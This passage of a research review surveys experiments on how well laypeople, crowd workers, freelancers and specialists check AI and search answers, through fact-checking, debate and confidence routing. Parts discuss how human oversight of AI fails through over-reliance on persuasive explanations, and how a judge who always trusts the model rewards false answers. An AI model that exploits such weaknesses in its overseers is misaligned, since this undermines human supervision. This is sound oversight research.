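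Students answered 43% of the questions correctly without search results, 65% when most results were correct and 23% when most were incorrect. If the reviews are treated as a perfect expert score, mostly correct results closed 39% of the gap between that score and the students' score without search results. Mostly incorrect results widened the gap by 35%, even though every page contained two correct results and one of them was always among the top three. None of the students who saw mostly incorrect results about cinnamon as a treatment for diabetes gave the right answer, compared with half of those who saw no results.

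Knowing more about a treatment gave students some protection against incorrect search results. When most results were incorrect, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Even the more knowledgeable students did no better than students who had seen no results.

The students could not write their own queries, so the experiment measures the effect of the results, not how often a real search would produce them. But the proportions were realistic. Pogacar and colleagues cite White and Hassan's earlier finding that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for treatment queries described the treatment as helpful. For some ineffective treatments, Pogacar and colleagues could not find eight pages saying the treatment was ineffective, so they used pages about side effects instead. This may have made the mostly correct results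 less useful.

The 5.7-point increase for fresh news is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when people check technical answers. People's tendency to adopt the view most of their results support seems more likely to carry over. How often that view is right will vary by subject. Searching for a statin and an antibiotic by name should lead to drug references, while searching for a herbal remedy may lead mostly to people selling it.

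On a technical question, copying words from the answer into a search may lead to better sources. A phrase from a false headline leads to the sites that spread the headline, but a technical term such as "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" leads to clinical research. A chatbot's wrong answer could contain either kind of phrase, and the person checking it may not know the difference.

### The dispute over "do your own research"

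QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, encourages people to "do the research" themselves. Aslett and colleagues suggest that this advice could mislead people more effectively than one might expect, because their searches may bring up pages that support the conspiracy. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism research, points out how powerful it is for people to feel that they have worked an idea out for themselves. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers checking an AI's answers also became more confident in them after doing research.

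The main objection to lay research is that experts have already studied the question, so a layperson who disagrees with them after an evening's reading is more likely to be wrong than they are. Levy adds that laypeople can't reliably judge which experts to trust, so research may give them reasons to reject good advice without helping them tell when those reasons are bad.

People have reasons besides accuracy to look something up. Someone who accepts that cloudy nights are warmer may still want to know why, and can do more with the fact once they understand it. Research also helps people make their own decisions. A neurologist can tell a patient how much longer riluzole might help her live, but the patient has to decide whether that is worth the side effects. Reading about the drug beforehand can help her ask better questions and explain what matters to her.

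People who defer to experts also need to do some research, because they have to decide whom to trust. Pogacar and colleagues describe the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer. He used the search engine Baidu and found a hospital offering an experimental treatment, apparently through an advertisement. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the treatment, but it did not help. A friend who used Google outside China later told him that there was no scientific evidence it would work. He died in 2016, aged 21. With a better search, he could have learned in time not to trust the hospital.

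The experiments provide evidence about accuracy but hardly any about understanding or autonomy, since people only had to give a verdict or an opinion. They also tested searching with little guidance, so they are not evidence against teaching lateral reading. But autonomy depends partly on accuracy. Wei Zexi's family made their own decision, but it was a worse one because they relied on false information. The case for lay research is therefore strongest when people use it to understand expert advice or check who is giving it, and weakest when they use a page of search results to overrule experts who agree.

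## Crowd workers fact-checking single sentences written by AI

Most of what a chatbot tells people has been known for a long time, so it should be easier to check than the fresh news in Aslett and colleagues' experiments. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well crowd workers could check AI-written text one sentence at a time.

### Rating 1,918 sentences

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the researchers' example of a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green. The rater sees the whole answer but judges only one sentence, which says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

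The researchers recruited 475 raters through Prolific, a platform that finds people for paid online studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Raters could research the sentences online and spent about two and a half minutes on each.

The correct answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three other raters, whom Google had trained in fact-checking. These raters were not subject specialists, so the study compares crowd workers with trained fact-checkers, not with experts. It also had no group that worked without search, so it can't show how much search narrowed the gap between the two groups.

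Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, although an appendix gives 84.7%. Either figure is lower than one might expect. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right (p = 0.751) and made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three were right would be

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.90

The actual majority vote was less than 90% accurate, so raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences, and voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Some sentences were presumably harder than others, and several raters may have found the same misleading page.

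An AI rater did better than the crowd, at 87.7%. Jain and colleagues built it by training a Gemini model on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict.

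### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

The share of valid runs that agreed with the final verdict also gave a measure of the AI rater's confidence. Confidence is high if 95% of the runs call a sentence accurate, but close to a coin toss if only 55% do. This measure was fairly well calibrated, so the AI was wrong more often when its runs disagreed.

Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority verdict for the rest. That sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to

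87.7% + (280/1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

The crowd was less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result, because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. When the researchers later gave raters evidence that the AI had selected, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Routing of this kind can't catch errors the AI makes confidently. The AI rater misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and roughly 125 of those errors were in sentences that weren't sent to people. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

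The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They acknowledge this, and a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain probably isn't due only to the choice of threshold.

The gain from routing by confidence was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain. The study used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wide mixture of tasks, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles and graduate science. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was far too small a difference for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

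### Evidence with and without a verdict

The AI rater could also help people directly. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the AI's output, such as its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict or stated confidence. The researchers warned all of them that the AI could be wrong.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Raters who had this help were right 73.3% of the time. The paper reports 69.3% for unaided raters in one place and 67.3% in another. The lower figure fits its more detailed results better, and would make the gain six points instead of four.

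| What raters saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit on these sentences, because the AI was wrong on about 40% of them.

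Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because the AI can find a good source and still misread it. If it quotes a page giving the vitamin C content of strawberries and then makes a mistake in its calculation, a rater who sees only the quotation can still do the calculation correctly, while one who also sees a confident explanation may not try.

Search results alone made no significant difference, so much of the benefit seems to have come from having the relevant lines picked out for the raters. Showing raters two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts didn't help either. They did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored it.

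In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus seems to have made unaided raters more careful with the sentences the AI got wrong, and their accuracy on those sentences rose from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much with or without the bonus.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, this raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model's own answer was right. When its answer was wrong, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

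### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this and similar tasks. Individual raters working without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, but practice plausibly explains much of it.

The quotations no longer helped these raters significantly. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They had presumably become good at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's help added little besides its mistakes.

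This makes the earlier 91.3% harder to interpret. The researchers compared it with the 89.3% from unaided raters in the first round, but people from all the previous rounds could join the group that had the quotations, so many in that group may have had more practice. In the last round, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with those who had the quotations. The quotations probably helped beginners, as the comparison of the ten groups shows, but practice may explain some of the two-point rise.

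It is still encouraging that people with no special background came close to trained fact-checkers after what was probably modest practice. Their task was largely to find a reliable page and compare it with a sentence.

### Where looking things up stops being enough

In Xu and colleagues' study, performance fell quickly as the task moved away from simple lookup. The 420 participants came from a group that Prolific lists as fact-checkers. They could use the web and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on the AI. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than ten minutes on each question.

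| Question set | What it asks for | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Single facts | 79.8% |
| FACTS Search | Facts, often several in a chain | 58.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science, four options | 38.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 9.5% |

These people answered questions instead of judging answers, so the figures show only how the difficulty grows. The GPQA figure is also doubtful because the correct answer was always listed first, which could have helped anyone who noticed or who tended to pick the first option.

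In FACTS Search, people beat the AI on questions that needed one lookup, such as which film produced by Catherine Deneuve is the oldest. They did worse on questions that needed more than one, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Answering that takes one lookup for the year (1940) and another for the winner (Franklin Roosevelt). Both are easy, but each extra lookup is another chance to make a mistake.

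Splitting such a question into parts can help. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, pass the rest to people and combine the results. This raised the accuracy of people's majority answer from 45% to 55% on 20 FACTS Search questions that were difficult for the model, but lowered it from 50% to 8% on 12 GPQA questions. Both samples are tiny. Some of the GPQA failures occurred because the model confidently answered every part itself and reached the wrong answer.

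A task that takes several lookups is therefore still a lookup task, as long as someone can say which facts to look up and how to combine them. It requires expert reasoning when deciding which facts matter, or how to combine them, is itself difficult.

Suppose a man with no symptoms tests positive on a screening test for a disease and asks a chatbot what the result means. It replies that the test detects 90% of cases, that it wrongly comes back positive for only 9% of people without the disease, and that he should take a positive result seriously and see a doctor. He can confirm both figures in the manufacturer's leaflet, and the advice is sensible. He concludes that he has about a 90% chance of having the disease.

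The answer left out how common the disease is. If one in 100 people like him has it, then among 1,000 such people 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but about 89 of them also test positive. Of the 98 people with positive results, 9 are ill, so his chance is about 9%.

Nothing in the chatbot's reply is false, so a rater who checked it sentence by sentence could mark all of it accurate. Checking might not have helped even if the chatbot had stated the 90% conclusion, because Jain and colleagues told raters to treat a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, and there is no page about this particular man's chances. To find the mistake, a checker has to ask how common the disease is, and someone who doesn't know that this matters has no reason to ask. After that, finding the correct answer takes one lookup and some simple arithmetic.

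Researchers in automated fact-checking have met the same problem. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines what language models leave out when they discuss a news story with one another, notes that losing a caveat or condition can make the remaining facts misleading. Splitting an answer into smaller claims doesn't solve this, because the missing condition isn't in any of them. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

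Software can still check some reasoning. The same survey describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filed figures and uses a program to test whether the arithmetic is consistent. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. This works because the figures are on file and the rules for combining them are fixed in advance.

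The harder kind of checking is difficult even for people who know the field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and chose reports on questions they had set themselves. The researchers hid some claims whose status they already knew among the others, and planted an error in four fifths of these, such as a misread source, a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

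The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Jain and colleagues' crowd workers scored 75.1%, but the figures aren't comparable because the specialists checked far more difficult claims, most of them deliberately wrong. The results do show that some sentences are much harder to check than others. A sentence in a research report may summarise a dozen papers and, according to Huang and colleagues, take hours to verify.

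The specialists did much better when AI systems disputed their verdicts and supplied evidence for them to assess. After four rounds of this, they were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. Evidence helped them more than it helped the crowd workers, perhaps because the specialists could judge its quality. But the AI systems were stronger in each round, so the improvement doesn't measure the specialists' judgement alone.

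### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions published in 2025, was designed to separate finding an answer from checking it. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started with a fact, such as a person's name, and added conditions until only that answer fitted. They then made sure that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading AI models failed to find it. If another person could answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder.

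Suppose a question asks for a novelist who meets five conditions, and 1,000 novelists might qualify. Going through them one at a time may take 1,000 lookups or more. Checking a suggested name takes only five, one for each condition, and may be done in minutes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer set of questions about recent events, tested would-be question writers on ten BrowseComp questions. The candidates had to search for at least two hours before giving up, and needed to solve only two of the ten to qualify.

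This is the most favourable case for a non-expert judging an AI's answer, because the question lists every condition the answer must meet and each one can be looked up. A person who could never have found the novelist can still reject a wrong one, as long as they check all five conditions. Stopping after three or four is risky, because wrong answers to such questions are often nearly right. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures by an AI search agent on such questions. In about half, the agent found no answer, and in most of the rest it settled on one that met only some of the conditions.

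Even five successful lookups don't prove that the answer is the only one. A second novelist might also meet all five conditions and be the one the question was after, and ruling that out means going back to the other 999. LiveBrowseComp checked its own work for this problem by using several language models to generate rival answers, which people then tested against the conditions. BrowseComp's users can rely on the question writers to have made the answer unique, but someone with an ordinary question can't.

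Many expert questions don't list the conditions a correct answer must satisfy. A physicist who is told the answer to a GPQA chemistry question, for example, has nothing obvious to look up, and checking the answer may require the same chemistry as working it out.

Jason Wei, who led the work on BrowseComp, points out in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may also take longer than writing it. At the speed of Jain and colleagues' raters, checking a 40-sentence answer would take more than an hour and a half, while a chatbot can write one in seconds.

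Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as by preparing an answer key or tests for a computer program. The same is true of the screening test. If someone who understood the problem had written in the manufacturer's leaflet that only about one in 11 people without symptoms who test positive has the disease, the man could have corrected his mistake by reading that line.

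## Freelancers checking an AI's answers in law, surgery and Lojban

The crowd workers who fact-checked Gemini's sentences could often tell whether a sentence was true by finding a single web page. The task in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment was closer to that of the woman with the antibiotic. They gave participants an AI's whole answer to an expert question, including its reasoning, and about 20 minutes with a browser to decide whether to believe it.

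The researchers hired 106 UK freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, choosing people who had already done a short version of the task carefully. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions, 12 each in contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

The legal and surgical questions came from published study materials. The researchers reworded them, added irrelevant details and made sure that a Google search for the new wording didn't return the original. Experts then confirmed that each question still had a clear answer. Participants could look up the relevant law or medicine but not the question itself.

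The study did not exclude people with relevant training. Of 116 people, including a separate group of ten described below, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and 3 had learned a constructed language. Most participants were therefore non-experts in all the subjects, though 48 had a postgraduate qualification. In the main analysis, relevant experience made no significant difference.

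### From a first guess to a final estimate

One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B. Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was to be correct. Someone who knew no Lojban would presumably leave it at 50%.

They then clicked a button to see GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 had translated the sentence piece by piece, defined *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chosen A. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was usually but not always right, so a participant might now move the slider to 75% for A.

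The research came next, with a screen recorder running and other AI tools forbidden. One recording shows a participant typing both words into Google and finding a dictionary that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. This takes a little care, because the word "cry" appears in the results for both Lojban words. But yelling is the wrong kind of crying for a funeral, so the participant might finish at 95% for A. (The percentages in this example are invented.)

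Across all the questions, people who saw only the AI's answer raised the probability they gave the correct option from just above 50% to about 79%, averaged as log odds. This rise doesn't show that research improved their judgement, because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. People who simply became surer of everything it told them would also have given the correct options higher probabilities on average.

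### Three groups with almost the same score

About half of the participants, chosen at random, also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to test its own answer. A separate group of ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and search | 74% | 4 points |
| AI's answer, suggested questions and search | 73% | 6 points |
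| Search only | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | – |

The suggested questions did not help overall. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Experts reviewed the 72 suggestions for the 12 questions that the AI had answered wrongly and judged that only 28 would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten of the 18 suggestions for surgery were useful, compared with 4 of 18 for Lojban.

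The search-only result is much too uncertain to show that seeing an AI's answer is useless. The researchers did not randomly assign the ten people in the search-only group, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%. With so much variation, an average based on ten people could easily be off by eight or nine points. Even if the groups had been comparable, the effect of seeing the answer could have been anywhere from a drop in accuracy of about eight points to a gain of about ten.

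The groups may also have reached similar averages in different ways. If every person had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. The scores of people who saw only the AI's answer had a standard deviation of just 4 points, so these people must often have got the same questions right and wrong. This could be because most of them followed the AI, or because some questions were hard for everyone. Scores in the search-only group varied far more, presumably because these people depended on their own searching.

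The two best searchers in that group scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues used recordings of these two people's searches to train GPT-4o, a later model, to imitate them. GPT-4o was no more accurate when it imitated the searches than when it was simply asked the question.

Search alone seems to have closed a fair part of the gap to experts. People without help scored only slightly above 50% on questions like these. If the search-only group would have scored 50% to 55% without the web, searching closed 40% to 46% of the gap to a perfect score. That is probably a larger share than on GPQA, whose makers tested their questions on outsiders with web access, which Recchia and colleagues did not do.

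### Becoming surer of wrong answers

After 20 minutes of research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answers than they had been just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that had no bearing on which option was right. For example, two of the suggested questions about the Lojban sentence were whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" and whether another phrase means "can only". Both options contain these words, so a participant is equally likely to confirm the translations whether A or B is correct. In Goldman's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so confirming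 them is no evidence for either option. A participant who does so may still become more confident in the AI's answer.

The first wave's instructions may have made this worse by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. People in the second wave didn't have to do these extra checks and could earn a bonus for accuracy, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

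Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. Some questions may be misleading, so that the pages a non-expert finds support the wrong option whether or not an AI has recommended it. Researchers could test this by giving a large, randomly chosen group the same questions without the AI's answers and checking whether they also become more confident in the wrong options.

The suggested questions lowered people's confidence in the AI's right answers but not in its wrong ones, so they did not help people see which answers to doubt.

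People can sometimes sense when they are wrong. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, crowd workers judged whether statements were true, some with a language model's labels and explanations. Wrong labels misled them, but they reported lower confidence when relying on the model led them to make a mistake. If that held for expert questions, a supervisor could send low-confidence answers to someone else.

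### Why checking should be easier than answering

A person would have to learn some Lojban grammar to translate the funeral sentence unaided. With the AI's answer and the two options, they only have to look up two words. A supplied answer narrows the search and gives the reader specific claims to test.

Bowman and colleagues ran two tests in 2022, one with MMLU exam questions and one with questions about a story of some 5,000 words. Checking a chatbot's answers worked well in the story test, where people had five minutes to answer, too little time to read the whole story. They averaged 49% alone and 77% with a chatbot that had the full text, while the chatbot scored 67% at best by itself. Because participants had the story in front of them, they could check a claim in seconds by asking the chatbot for quotations or searching the story for an unusual word it had mentioned.

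On the MMLU questions, people had no text to check the chatbot against, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that they deferred to it when they didn't know the answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. If she guesses on the rest, her expected score is 55. Suppose also that a chatbot gets 31 of those 40 right and 35 of the other 60, scoring 66. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the chatbot on the other 60, she scores 75.

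These invented numbers come close to the real averages of 57%, 66% and 75%, even though the person never checks anything the chatbot tells her. A better chatbot that also knew the 40 answers she knows would score 75 alone, and she would add nothing, so gains of this kind should shrink as models learn more. Checking an answer about a story against the text doesn't depend on prior knowledge in the same way. On MMLU, people did worse when they talked with the chatbot for longer, but Recchia and colleagues found no sign of this on the reading questions.

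How much a check helps also depends on the person doing it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper about people deciding whether to accept one model's answer, bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and three checks at most 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

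That calculation holds only if the limits apply to each check regardless of what came before. They may not, because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next. Some checks can also never catch a wrong answer, such as translating only the words that both Lojban sentences share.

### How an explanation can make checking harder

People who are given an answer can anchor on it, which means their own judgment stays too close to it. One participant in Bowman and colleagues' study found it helpful to ask the chatbot for specific facts before asking for its overall answer, to avoid being "primed into believing false answers". The freelancers could not do this because they started with the chatbot's answer.

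Detail can also persuade people when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as deceptive as possible, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT called the claim true or false based on the same paragraphs.

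| What people saw | Right overall | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The explanations saved a lot of time and seemed just as good overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed the errors. Some said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others said they knew nothing about the topic, so they trusted ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues later found the same advantage for evidence shown without a verdict.

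Si and colleagues also showed people two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than those who had only the Wikipedia paragraphs. Showing the paragraphs together with a single explanation did not help either.

Deferring to an AI is often sensible for people who do not know the subject. Someone who knows nothing about surgery has good reason to accept an AI's answer if they hear that it is usually right. But a person who always defers also accepts all of the AI's mistakes.

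### The score for accepting every answer

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the freelancers' 48 questions, so anyone who accepted all of its answers would have scored 75% in a few minutes. The freelancers did slightly worse, averaging 74% or 73% after up to 16 hours of research each, for which the researchers paid $17.50 a question.

How good checkers need to be depends on the AI. Suppose it is right on a share *a* of two-option questions. Its checkers correct a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of its right ones. Checking raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

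c(1 − a) > s × a, or c/s > a/(1 − a)

When the AI is right 75% of the time, people must be three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for half of the answers they reject to be wrong. When it is right 95% of the time, they must be 19 times as likely.

The results of Recchia and colleagues' first experiment include these two shares, which the freelancers' results lack. 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, without web access. The methods section identifies the chatbot as GPT-3.5, although the paper also mentions GPT-4. The chatbot's usual answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. On 72 of these 192 questions, or 38%, the person still answered correctly. Participants answered 71% of all the questions correctly, so they must have rejected about 18% of the chatbot's right answers.

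| Experiment | AI alone | People with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (doubtful sentences, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts) | 60.5% | 69.8% | 45% | 14% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues (first experiment) | 75% | 71% | 38% | 18% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Si and colleagues (explanations) | 78% | 74% | 35% | 13% | 2.7 | 3.5 |

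In all three experiments, people were two to three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This improved accuracy when the AI was right 60% of the time, but not when it was right 75% or 78% of the time. The questions and participants differed, so the similar ratios may be partly a coincidence. But they suggest that as an AI improves, people who check its answers with the same skill could start to lower accuracy instead of raising it.

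Even the 38% overstates how many errors people detected. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

The same pattern appears outside research on oversight. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI.

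But accuracy is not all that matters in an oversight method. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes OpenTrust, a method in which the judge always believes the AI. With a capable, mostly truthful model, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any method that relies on a weak judge. Yet it provides no oversight, and a model trained this way would be rewarded as much for a false answer as for a true one.

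They therefore propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(judge's belief in a true answer) − log(judge's belief in a false answer)

Each belief is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after the AI has argued for it. If the judge believes true answers with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. For OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

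In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the chatbot's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer, but rewards based on their verdicts would still have favoured right answers over wrong ones. Such people may therefore still provide a useful training signal, though they should not have the final say on which answers are right.

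### Debates and tests with newer models

Debate is another way to help a judge. Two people or AI systems argue for opposing answers, and researchers usually compare this with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI systems in those roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that accuracy varied less among its 21 human judges with debate than with a single adviser, mainly because they differed greatly in how well they resisted an adviser arguing for a wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), both human and AI judges did better with debate than with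 a single adviser. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that such results mostly show that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method outperformed a harder baseline, a modern frontier model that chooses which answer to defend. Experiments from 2026 with newer models have not clearly shown such a result.

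*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after reading a short debate or getting advice from a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 51% to 49%.

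The debates clearly changed some mistaken beliefs, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The group started below 50%, so about half of the gain could have come from people losing faith in their first answer and guessing again. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up only 28% of the total. Because the researchers told the single adviser which side to take, the experiment can't show whether debate works better than accepting the answer the model would have chosen.

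Xu and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the model's. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it was unsure. People were right on 28.4% of these questions without help and 38.3% with it, while the model's first choice was right on 37.7%. People with help therefore beat the model by less than one question.

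## Laypeople diagnosing medical cases with search, symptom checkers and chatbots

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study chose between two options when they checked an AI's answers about surgery. Someone who wakes up with a severe headache has no such list, and must decide what might be wrong and how urgently to get help. Many people then turn to the web. Doctors have long worried that it will mislead or frighten patients, and some governments have run advertising campaigns telling people not to google their symptoms.

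### Before and after twelve minutes of searching

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, tested how much searching helps. They gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 vignettes, short written cases with an agreed correct answer, and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and decided how urgently the person needed care and where to get it (triage). They then searched the web however they liked, for about 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

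A diagnosis counted as correct if any of the three guesses was right. The main triage score was also lenient, because it only recorded whether people distinguished cases that needed care within a day from cases that could wait. For comparison, 21 primary care physicians at Harvard Medical School answered the same vignettes without using the internet.

| | Laypeople before searching | Laypeople after searching | Physicians without the internet |
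|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 49.8% | 54.0% | 95.7% |
| Triage | 74.5% | 74.1% | 91.2% |

For diagnosis, the share of the gap that search closed was

(54.0 − 49.8) / (95.7 − 49.8) = 4.2/45.9, or about 9%

Searching the web closed none of the gap between laypeople's triage scores and a perfect score. In Westbrook and colleagues' experiment, doctors and nurses closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score when they searched, so searching the web seems to help people much more if they already know some medicine.

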